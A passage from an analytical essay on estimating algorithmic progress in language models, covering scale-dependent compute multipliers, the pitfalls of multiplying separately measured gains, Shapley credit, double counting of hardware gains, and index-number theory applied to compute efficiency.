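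The gap is also wider at the lower of the two loss thresholds that Gundlach and colleagues report. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the irreducible part) and 29 times less at 4.4 (2.5 above it). The rounded coefficients give slightly smaller gaps, 6.8 and 25. Models with these losses are very weak, with perplexities of about 200 and 80.

The gains from other changes looked much closer to constant across scales. The team built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later refinements, including how the network encodes word order and how it keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. Replacing the usual optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, with an older one also left the exponent nearly unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues treat all of these changes as scale-invariant.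 That is reasonable within their range but less safe beyond it. On the published coefficients, the gain from the four refinements rises from a factor of about 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP to about 2 at 1.3 × 10^22.

To compare their results with the figure of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their budget for a notable model of 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 to a later correction in how developers chose the size of their models, and about 2.6 to everything else. Together these make a total of 3,360. The first two factors depend on scale and multiply to 1,309 before rounding. Since

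$$\frac{\ln 1{,}309}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx 0.88$$

they account for 88 per cent of the progress counted in orders of magnitude. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The authors suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, errors in the exponents or a long tail of small innovations could explain the rest.

The multiplier depends heavily on which model's budget is held fixed. A modern Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 3,600. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the ratio is 365. Both ratios come from the same gain function, evaluated at different budgets. The total of 3,360 takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the newer model's budget. If it is the LSTM's budget, the coefficients give a factor of about 234 for a well-proportioned early Transformer, and multiplying by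 the same 2.6 gives a total of about 600.

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute gain over earlier architectures at a factor of 6.6 for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 for 10^25. In their equation, the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same 4.6 percent at every size, so the estimated gain can barely grow with scale. If the advantage does grow in the real data, that growth would have to appear in another part of the equation, for instance as progress over time.

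### Correcting the balance between parameters and text

The factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla correction, which led developers to train smaller models on more text. In 2020, an OpenAI paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters, with parameters *N* growing as *C*^0.73 and training data *D* as *C*^0.27. The Chinchilla paper found that *N* and *D* should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out some parameters, and a warm-up period of the same length in every run.

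Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction by taking DeepMind's fitted loss formula as true:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For a budget *C*, Kaplan's rule sets the number of parameters *N* and the number of text fragments *D*, which together determine the loss *L*. A run with the best balance of *N* and *D* needs about 5.4 × 10^19/(*L* − 1.69)^6.5 operations to reach the same loss, and the gain is *C* divided by that number. At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule prescribes about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion fragments, while the best balance is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion fragments. A run with the best balance would match the loss from Kaplan's rule with a seventh of the compute.

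The table shows the gain from this correction next to the gain from replacing the LSTM. Both are calculated from the published formulas, with the older method's budget held fixed.

| Older method's budget (FLOP) | LSTM to modern Transformer | Kaplan's rule to the best balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1,200 | 18 |

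The second gain falls before it rises, so a difference in exponents can't describe it. Kaplan's rule makes models too small at very low compute budgets, is nearly right around 10^19 FLOP, and makes them too large at higher budgets. A researcher who tested the new rule only at 10^19 FLOP would have found almost no gain.

How much real developers gained depends on how closely they had followed the old rule, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models. GPT-3 used about 1.7 fragments of text per parameter, while Kaplan's rule in the form above gives about 0.2 at the same compute budget. With GPT-3's actual proportions, the loss formula gives a gain of about 3 from rebalancing, compared with 11 for a model that followed the rule exactly. Ho and colleagues formulated the old rule differently and found a gain of 1.75 at the size of GPT-2 and 4 at the size of PaLM, a much larger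 Google model from 2022. The two calculations give different gains at large budgets, but in both the gain is larger at large budgets than at small ones.

### Mixtures of experts

Many recent models replace some layers of the Transformer with a collection of smaller networks called experts. A component called a router sends each fragment of text to only a few of these experts. This mixture-of-experts design lets a model have many more parameters without doing much more arithmetic per fragment. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every fragment.

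Gundlach and colleagues did not test the design, but counted it in their total as a constant factor of 2, based on earlier papers. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), an early study of whether the gain changes with scale, compared 168 models with up to 512 experts and found that routing helped at every size, but helped less as models grew. However, Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the largest ones to reach their full performance.

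Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of training text and the size of the experts and found the opposite result. From more than 100 runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, they estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. On their fitted curves, the factor is above 40 when the mixture-of-experts model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

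Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found a smaller gain that also grows with compute, reaching a little over 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time. They then trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion fragments of text, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. This confirms a roughly sevenfold saving at one compute budget, but the evidence that the saving grows still comes from runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

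Both fits imply that the gain grows fairly slowly with compute. Going from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude is about 15 per cent for each tenfold increase, and the coefficients of Tian and colleagues imply roughly 25 per cent. The comparable figure for replacing the LSTM is 90 per cent. The fits disagree more about the size of the gain, because 20 at 10^20 FLOP and 7 at 10^22 can't both describe the same improvement. The studies used different designs and different dense models for comparison, so they may not be measuring quite the same improvement.

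The gain can disappear at the smallest scales. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, ran over 2,000 training experiments and found that mixture-of-experts models with 10 or 20 million active parameters never beat dense ones. From 50 million upwards, even badly chosen mixture-of-experts designs often did. When the team trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much text and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, their compute and results both came close to those of the 50-million models. This suggests that the gain requires a minimum amount of compute rather than a minimum number of parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a loss curve rather than its exponents. If only *A* changes, the gain is the same at every scale, so the growth in the gain may depend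 on how developers add experts as their budgets rise.

The research group Forethought thinks the constant factor of 2 is too low. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Krajewski and Tian's results to argue that the decomposition understates how much progress depends on scale. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, if the gains simply multiply. But Gundlach and colleagues count innovations only up to 2023, and some of the better designs came later.

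Other improvements may lose value as runs grow. Forethought cites a paper which reports that filtering training data helps at small compute budgets but hurts at very large ones. If that holds generally, a developer who measured a filter's benefit in small experiments and multiplied it into an estimate for a frontier model would get the direction of the effect wrong.

### How far the small experiments reach

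The evidence that most progress depends on scale comes largely from a few small networks. The largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues used roughly 10^17 FLOP, by the rule that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, and the final experiments took only three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about five orders of magnitude higher. Even the threshold with the gap of 29 seems to need some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve reaches it only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is above the largest runs.

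Small errors in an exponent become large over that distance. The exponents of the modern Transformer and the LSTM differ by 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues made this gap a quarter larger and a quarter smaller while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without adjusting *A*, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that version also changes the predicted losses within the experiments, so it combines two kinds of error. In all the tests, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for the larger share of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

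The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, which is small next to 0.0065, but it covers only the scatter of the points around the curve. It leaves out the possibility that someone could have trained the LSTMs better. In the study's own preparations, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the settings that earlier researchers recommended. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have done little comparable work on large LSTMs. Exponents also vary with the text and how it is split. Gundlach and colleagues cite values for the Transformer from 0.092 to 0.154. Some of that variation would presumably affect both architectures and leave the gap between them unchanged, but nobody has shown that all of it would.

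The experiments may have favoured the LSTM because they used passages of only 128 fragments. Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may handle long passages better than networks that process text word by word, so the gap could be larger at realistic lengths.

There is also evidence of substantial progress that growing budgets can't explain. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Because the target stayed the same, an old improvement could not have added more to this gain as other developers trained larger models. The figure measures time, so it includes engineering optimisations that save no operations. Even so, it is much larger than the modest constant gains in the decomposition would suggest. Either those gains leave out a lot, such as better data,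 or progress at small scale has been faster since 2023.

These gain functions are all for loss, so they leave out reinforcement learning. In that stage a model tries a problem with a checkable answer many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If a model almost never succeeds, there is little to strengthen, so Forethought expects the gain to depend on scale here too. It points out that nobody has measured this gain as a function of compute. Measuring it would require separating the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of earlier training, and an agreed way to test how well the model handles problems unlike those it practised on.

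## Whether separate gains can be multiplied together

Forecasters who multiply separately measured gains assume that the combined gain equals the product of the separate ones. They would need this assumption even if every improvement saved the same share of compute in runs of every size. Researchers can test it by changing several components at once and comparing the measured gain with the product.

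### Removing one component at a time

Most estimates for single components come from ablations. The researcher starts with a complete modern system, replaces one component with its older version, retrains the model and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 1.44 times as much, the researcher credits the newer component with a 1.44-fold gain. Testing ten components this way requires only eleven models.

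Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They tried several learning rates for each altered model and compared the models at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
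| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm normalisation | LayerNorm normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through the network, and an activation function is the non-linear rule that each unit applies to its input. Each gain is a ratio, so it seems natural to multiply them. Multiplying the gains from the rotary encoding (1.44) and SwiGLU (1.17) gives a predicted combined gain of about 1.68.

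### Predicted and measured gains

The retro Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues built for their scaling experiments also tests the product rule, because it combines the older activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from the single ablations implies that the modern Transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times.

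The team made the same comparison for all the changes they had measured since the LSTM, taken together. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. This result adds little independent evidence, because it comes from multiplying the first comparison's predicted gain of 3.55 and measured gain of 1.33 by the same gain of about 6 for going from the LSTM to the retro Transformer. Both predictions are therefore too high by a factor of about 2.7, for the same reason. Neither comparison tests whether the switch of architecture interacts with the later refinements.

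The size of the shortfall also depends on how the team measured the joint gain. They took the 1.33 from curves fitted to runs of 10^16 FLOP and above, but a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15 FLOP. When they used individual training curves, which seem closer to how they measured the single components, the modern Transformer's advantage was 2.7 over the retro one and 5.9 over the LSTM. Compared with the 2.7, the predicted 3.55 is too high by a factor of only 1.3. The product still overstates the joint gain, but probably by less than in the headline comparison.

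Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Ford Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who used that swap to measure how much the modern engine contributes would overestimate it, and would do the same for the gearbox and the brakes by swapping those. Similarly, an old Transformer component may reduce performance more when combined with modern components than it did with components from its own time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar interpretation of the result, describing the retro and modern Transformers as two packages whose parts worked particularly well together.

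The analogy explains the direction of the error, but not which components clash or how large the shortfall would be for another set of changes. Poor tuning could produce the same pattern, since each altered model kept most of the settings chosen for the modern design. One way to test the analogy would be to add each modern component by itself to the retro Transformer. If the analogy is right, most of them should help less there than the ablations suggest.

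*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) found better agreement in a larger test. The test combined five changes to a model with about 51 million active parameters: mixture-of-experts layers, the newer Muon optimiser, extra normalisation, a gate on the output of the attention layers, and a hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a kind of memory that needs less compute. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that each change was on in half the runs, and repeated each with a different random seed.

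On average, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019. Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, with small interactions that appeared again in the repeated runs. The interactions are small for the package as a whole, but less so for some of its parts. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, the figures imply that the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by 0.024 with it, so Muon cuts the hybrid's benefit by about half. Other pairs, such as the experts and the extra normalisation, lower the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, which partly offsets such overlaps in the total.

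Adding the attention gate by itself to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as the extra normalisation did on average. But across the 16 combinations, the gate's average benefit was roughly zero. A developer who tested it alone and multiplied in its gain would have counted an improvement that mostly disappears when the gate is combined with other changes.

These results are measured in loss and don't convert directly into compute multipliers. Loss curves flatten as compute grows, so the same fall in loss corresponds to a larger factor of compute in a better model. Changes that add up exactly in loss therefore would not multiply exactly in compute. Sengupta also ran only half the combinations, so some effects can't be separated. For instance, the measured interaction between Muon and the hybrid includes any joint effect of the gate, the normalisation and the experts.

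### Credit depends on the order

When changes interact, the gain from each one depends on which changes were already made. Suppose improvement A alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2, and B alone cuts it by a factor of 1.5, but both together cut it by a factor of 2.4 instead of the 3 given by the product rule.

If the developer adopts A first, A gets credit for a factor of 2 and B for the remaining 2.4/2 = 1.2. If the developer adopts B first, B gets credit for 1.5 and A for 2.4/1.5 = 1.6. The final system is the same either way, so nothing about it shows which order is correct.

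The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each contribution over all possible orders. Since gains multiply, the appropriate average here is the geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the orders of magnitude:

$$A:\ \sqrt{2 \times 1.6} \approx 1.79 \qquad\qquad B:\ \sqrt{1.5 \times 1.2} \approx 1.34$$

These multiply to 2.4, as they should. Gundlach and colleagues used a different rule when they put their small improvements into the larger decomposition. They shrank the total to fit the interaction tests without changing each component's share of the orders of magnitude. Their rule gives 1.74 for A and 1.38 for B.

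| How the credit is worked out | A | B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each added alone to the old system | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A first, then B | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| B first, then A | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Each removed alone from the new system | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.92 |
| Shapley average | 1.79 | 1.34 | 2.4 |
| Shrinking in proportion | 1.74 | 1.38 | 2.4 |

In this example, multiplying the gains from adding each change separately overstates the total, while multiplying the losses from removing each one separately (as in ablations) understates it, because each change is partly redundant once the other is present. When two changes help each other, additions understate the total and removals overstate it. If A and B together gave a gain of 4 instead of 2.4, the separate additions would still multiply to 3, but removing A would reduce the gain by a factor of 2.67 and removing B by a factor of 2, for a product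 of 5.33.

Gundlach and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that the product of the measured gains was larger than the joint gain, so their components on balance complement each other. Two data filters that remove the same bad pages overlap instead, but a forecaster who multiplies the gains from adding each filter alone also gets too large a number. The phrase "less than the product of the parts" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the gains were measured by adding parts or removing them.

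The Shapley average divides a known total fairly. The shares multiply to the whole, every order of adding the changes counts equally, and two changes with identical effects receive identical credit. It does not predict what happens in a new combination. No developer in the example gains 1.79 from A. Adding A to the old system gives 2, and adding it to a system that already has B gives 1.6. The 1.79 also gives no information about how A would work with a third improvement, C.

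### What the published Shapley shares divide

Two of the main studies of software progress report Shapley values, but neither divides credit among individual inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation that predicts image-recognition accuracy from the calendar year, the training compute and the amount of data. To explain the improvement from one model to another, they changed the three inputs one at a time, in all six orders, and averaged each input's contribution. The year stands for all algorithmic advances together, and its share of the credit was 71 per cent for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and 25 per cent for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to a later model, BiT-L.

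Ho and colleagues did the same for language models with four inputs: the number of parameters, the amount of text, and how efficiently models used each. They credited 81 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to growth in parameters and text, and 19 per cent to the two kinds of efficiency. Across all their comparisons, the share credited to algorithms ranged from 5 to 40 per cent. They warn that their model can't show how much specific innovations matter, and that experiments are better suited to that.

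The order matters in these studies even though both equations assume that software multiplies resources by a steady factor each year. This is because the studies divide up improvements in accuracy or perplexity, which don't change linearly with the logarithm of compute. Suppose a reducible loss of 1 falls by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and hardware and software each provide one such increase. Whichever comes first lowers the loss by 0.21 and the other lowers it by 0.16, even though their multipliers are equal and don't interact.

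A Shapley share therefore differs from a share of effective compute. Ho and colleagues compare a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with a millionfold growth in physical compute, which makes algorithms about 42 per cent of the total growth in orders of magnitude. That figure and the 19 per cent for GPT-3 cover different periods, but they would differ even over the same period, because the 42 per cent is a share of the growth in effective compute and the 19 per cent is a share of the fall in perplexity.

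### Counting hardware gains as software

Forecasters count a gain twice if they include it in both the software factor and physical compute. In one of two hypothetical examples in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a developer's chips run at 60 per cent of their maximum speed. The developer buys more chips, which communicate poorly with one another, and utilisation falls to 40 per cent. Engineering work brings it back to 60 per cent, and the developer reports a 1.5-fold software gain.

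Suppose the purchase doubled the number of chips, and the developer now performs twice as many operations per second as before. A forecaster who multiplies a doubling of compute by a software gain of 1.5 gets 3, which is too high. Without the engineering, the larger cluster would have been only 1.33 times as fast as the old one. The forecaster can therefore credit 1.33 to the chips and 1.5 to the engineers, or 2 to the chips and nothing to the engineers, but multiplying 2 by 1.5 counts the engineers' contribution twice.

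Byrnes's other example is a new chip that can do fast arithmetic at low precision, with fewer digits per number. Engineers adapt the training process so that the lower precision does little harm, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Neither the chip nor the engineering saves anything without the other. Removing either one loses the whole saving, so each seems to be worth a factor of 1.3, and multiplying the two overstates the gain as 1.69. This is the ablation error again, with hardware as one of the components.

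Byrnes offers these examples as a guess at how Dario Amodei arrived at a fourfold gain a year, or about 16,000-fold over seven years, and admits to still being confused by the figure. Amodei's wording is consistent with the guess, since he contrasts his estimate with an older one of 1.68-fold a year, which he notes left out efficiency and hardware. But the passage doesn't show that Anthropic counts any gain twice.

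This kind of engineering can add only so much, because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent. A commenter on the essay collected figures for five training systems between 2019 and 2025, which range from 30 to 55 per cent with no steady rise. If a team's utilisation fell every year and the team then restored it, reporting a gain of 1.5 each time, multiplying those gains would let it claim an elevenfold improvement after six years, even though its utilisation was the same as at the start.

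Counting operations instead of time or money prevents some of the confusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) lists FlashAttention, a faster way of running the attention layers, among the important algorithmic advances. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, like the engineering optimisations in nanochat. Either way of counting works as long as the hardware figure uses the same one. Low precision is more awkward, because a low-precision operation and a high-precision one each count as one FLOP.

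Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also cause double counting between software and compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Leaving the teacher out of the calculation makes this look like a 33-fold software gain. If the total for physical compute includes the teacher's training run, the same operations have raised both the software factor and the compute factor.

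### Measuring the whole package

Researchers can avoid both faults by comparing the complete old system with the complete new one on the same hardware. This gives one measured ratio that includes every interaction between the changes, and none of it comes from better chips.

A public competition to train the smallest version of GPT-2 measures the combined gain from many changes directly. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that reaching a fixed loss on eight H100 chips took 45 minutes in early 2024, about 3 minutes by January 2025 and later 2 minutes 20 seconds. The total gain is about 19-fold, from changes that include a new optimiser, extra connections between layers and some low-precision arithmetic. Sanderson and colleagues also measured a combination directly, and found a gain of up to 3.5-fold from changes they expected to help at every scale.

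A joint gain is specific to its conditions. The 19 is a saving in time, at one loss, for one small model on one type of chip, and it would be smaller on chips without fast low-precision arithmetic. To separate hardware gains from software gains, researchers need to run old and new software on both old and new machines. Ho and colleagues describe a study that did this for SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical constraints. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware handled about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. This test is harder to run for AI because some new software is useless on old chips.

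As with the LSTM, poor tuning of the old package can inflate the gain. Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablations that a Transformer needed 1.67 times as much compute with the older SGD optimiser as with AdamW. But they cite later work in which the right settings nearly closed that gap. They also found it almost impossible to scale up SGD training with large batches.

The main drawback of measuring gains jointly is that the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Fortune (2026) describes how Karpathy let an AI agent run 700 training experiments over two days. The agent found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small model, and together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger one by 11 per cent. Measuring that combined gain took one comparison, but finding the exact contribution of each change, by Shapley values or any other rule that accounts for every interaction,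 would require training the model with all 1,048,576 combinations of changes.

Forecasters keep multiplying separate gains together, including those who have shown the problem with doing so. To estimate total progress at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their measured joint gain of 7.9 by 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text, which gave 75.8. The last three factors come from other papers' experiments on other systems.

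## Choosing a baseline and the index-number problem

Comparing a complete old system with a complete new one avoids the errors that come from multiplying separate gains. But the result depends on which tasks researchers test, how they weight them, and what level of performance they require from both systems. Economists call the difficulty of choosing such weights the index-number problem and have argued about it since the nineteenth century.

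### Two bundles, two gains

Suppose an AI system translates pages and fixes bugs. With the old method, each task takes 100 units of compute. With the new method, translating a page takes 10 units and fixing a bug takes 50. Someone who wants one of each needs 200 units with the old method and 60 with the new, a 3.33-fold gain. Someone who wants ten translations and one bug fix needs 1,100 units with the old method and 150 with the new, a 7.33-fold gain. Both figures are correct, because each measures the gain for a different mix of tasks.

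An index number is a weighted summary of many changes in price or quantity between two situations. In this example, the price *p* of a task is the compute it takes, and its quantity *q* is how often people run it. Suppose people ran one of each task before the change and now run ten translations and one bug fix, because translation has become so cheap. With 0 for the old situation and 1 for the new, the two classic price indexes are

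$$P_L = \frac{\sum p_i^1 q_i^0}{\sum p_i^0 q_i^0} = \frac{60}{200} = 0.300 \qquad\qquad P_P = \frac{\sum p_i^1 q_i^1}{\sum p_i^0 q_i^1} = \frac{150}{1{,}100} \approx 0.136$$

The Laspeyres index *P_L*, from 1871, uses the old bundle, and the Paasche index *P_P*, from 1874, uses the new one. The gains are their reciprocals, 3.33 and 7.33. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call the two formulas equally plausible and suggest an even-handed average if a single answer is required. The geometric mean is the Fisher index:

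$$P_F = \sqrt{P_L \times P_P} \approx 0.202$$

This corresponds to a gain of 4.94. The Fisher index is named after the economist Irving Fisher, not Franklin Fisher, who worked on aggregate production functions.

### Irving Fisher's tests

Irving Fisher compared index formulas by testing whether they behaved sensibly. His time-reversal test requires an index's forward and backward values to multiply to 1, so if costs fall to a fifth going forwards, they should rise fivefold going backwards. The Laspeyres index fails this test. Its forward value is 0.30, but going backwards the "old" bundle is ten translations and one bug fix, whose cost rises by a factor of 7.33, so the product is 2.2. The arithmetic mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes also fails, with a product of 1.16. According to Diewert and Shimizu, the Fisher index is the only homogeneous symmetric average of the two that passes.

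An unweighted average of gains also fails this test. Averaging the tenfold and twofold gains gives 6, but averaging the cost ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.3, which is a gain of 3.33. Averaging compute multipliers across several benchmarks creates the same discrepancy. The geometric mean of the two gains, 4.47, passes the test, but it gives every task equal weight, including tasks that people rarely use.

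Another requirement, the product test, is that a price index multiplied by a matching quantity index equals the change in total spending. Spending in the example is total compute, which falls from 200 units to 150, a ratio of 0.75. Dividing by the Fisher price index of 0.202 gives a quantity index of 3.71. Output is therefore 3.71 times as large with three-quarters of the compute, so output per unit of compute rises by a factor of 3.71/0.75, which is again 4.94.

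Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, lists about twenty tests and finds that only the Fisher index satisfies all of them. Some of the tests are much older than Irving Fisher. One requires that if people buy the same bundle in both periods, the index must equal the change in the cost of that bundle. It dates back to the American Revolution, when the Massachusetts legislature used a fixed basket of goods to adjust soldiers' pay. Diewert warns that statisticians disagree about which tests matter and that another reasonable list can lead to another "best" formula.

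All these formulas compare two situations. Assigning a level to each situation separately is harder. It would need a price level *c*(*p*) that depends only on prices and a quantity level *f*(*q*) that depends only on quantities, with

$$c(p)\, f(q) = \sum p_i q_i$$

Diewert reproduces a short proof that no positive functions can do this for two or more goods if prices and quantities vary freely. Setting every price to 1 forces *f* to be proportional to the sum of the quantities, and setting every quantity to 1 forces *c* to be proportional to the sum of the prices. But the product of those two sums, even after scaling, does not generally equal the total found by multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the results. In the example, such levels would give the correct total of 200 units for the old situation but 330 for the new one, where the true total is 150. Levels become possible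 if quantities respond to prices in a sufficiently regular way, so anyone who uses a level of software in a takeoff model has to assume some such regularity.

Irving Fisher met resistance as soon as he presented his search for the best index-number formula to the American Statistical Association in 1920. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s*, find that critics such as Wesley Mitchell objected less to the formula he favoured than to the idea that one formula could suit every purpose.

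### Superlative indexes

The Törnqvist index weights the change in each price by its average share of spending in the two situations, working in logarithms:

$$\ln P_T = \sum \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i^0 + s_i^1)\,\ln\frac{p_i^1}{p_i^0}$$

Translation took half the compute in the old situation and takes two-thirds in the new one, so its weight is the average, 7/12. Bug fixing has a weight of 5/12. The gain is 10^(7/12) × 2^(5/12), or 5.11, which is close to the Fisher figure of 4.94.

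*Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) explained why such formulas work well. If people always choose the cheapest way of reaching a given result, we can infer from the quantities they choose how readily they substitute one good for another. An index is exact for a particular utility or production function if it gives the right answer whenever people optimise with that function. Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible function, one that can match, at a chosen point, the level, slopes and curvature of any well-behaved function with constant returns. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes are both superlative.

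The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes belong to a family with an adjustable parameter *r*, which is 2 for Fisher and 0 for Törnqvist. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, concludes that the choice among the usual members generally makes little difference. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, is less sure, and cites a study by Robert Hill that found growth rates calculated from American data were quite sensitive to *r*. In the two-task example, *r* = 10 gives a gain of 4.60.

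A superlative index accounts for people running more translations when translations become cheaper, but it doesn't account for improvements whose value depends on scale, because Diewert's functions assume constant returns to scale.

### The reference level

A price index can also answer a more specific question: how much more or less money does a household need to stay equally well off? The Russian economist Alexander Konüs worked out the theory in 1924. If *E*(*p*, *u*) is the lowest cost of reaching a standard of living *u* at prices *p*, the Konüs index is

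$$P_K(u) = \frac{E(p^1, u)}{E(p^0, u)}$$

There is one such index for every *u*, so the true rate of inflation can differ between households. Oulton (2007), in *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*, gives the example of a poor household that spends 60 per cent of its budget on food. If food prices rise by 20 per cent, the household needs close to 12 per cent more income to be as well off as before. A modern British household that spends 15 per cent on food needs at most 3 per cent more.

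The two households would agree if rich and poor people facing the same prices divided their budgets in the same proportions. Economists call such preferences homothetic. Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, showed that a cost-of-living index doesn't depend on the reference level only if preferences are homothetic, and that a parallel condition on technology applies to production. Actual households fall far short of this condition. Food fell from 25 to 15 per cent of British household budgets between 1975 and 1999, mainly because people spend a smaller share on food as they get richer.

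None of these economists was writing about AI, but a compute multiplier has the same form. Replace the standard of living with a level of performance *u*, and the old and new prices with the old and new methods. If *E*(*m*, *u*) is the compute that method *m* needs to reach *u*, the multiplier is *E*(old, *u*)/*E*(new, *u*), the reciprocal of a Konüs index. It is the same at every *u* if

$$E(m, u) = \frac{\varphi(u)}{A_m}$$

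where *A_m* is the software level of method *m* and φ(*u*) is the same function for every method. This is compute-augmenting software written as a cost. A scale-dependent improvement breaks the condition in the way that food does. A developer with 10^16 FLOP and a developer with 10^22 gain different amounts from the same invention, just as the two households lose different amounts from the same rise in food prices.

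This is why Gundlach and colleagues' published loss curves give multipliers of both 365 and 3,600 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The table also lists the loss above the irreducible part at which each multiplier applies, and a third multiplier midway between them.

| What is held fixed | Loss | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.31 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 365 |
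| Transformer budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,600 |
| Loss midway between the two (geometric mean) | 1.00 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^20 | 1,145 |

Comparing the two methods at the old method's budget is like using a Laspeyres index, because the older system is the baseline, and comparing them at the new method's budget is like using a Paasche index.

For loss curves of this form, a simple rule connects the two multipliers. If *f*(*B*) is the multiplier when the old budget is *B*, and *g*(*B*) is the multiplier when the new budget is *B*, then

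$$g(B) = f(B)^{\,\alpha_1/\alpha_0}$$

where α₀ and α₁ are the exponents of the old and new loss curves. Here their ratio is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. A forecaster who fixes the Transformer's budget therefore counts 39 per cent more orders of magnitude of progress (3.56 instead of 2.56).

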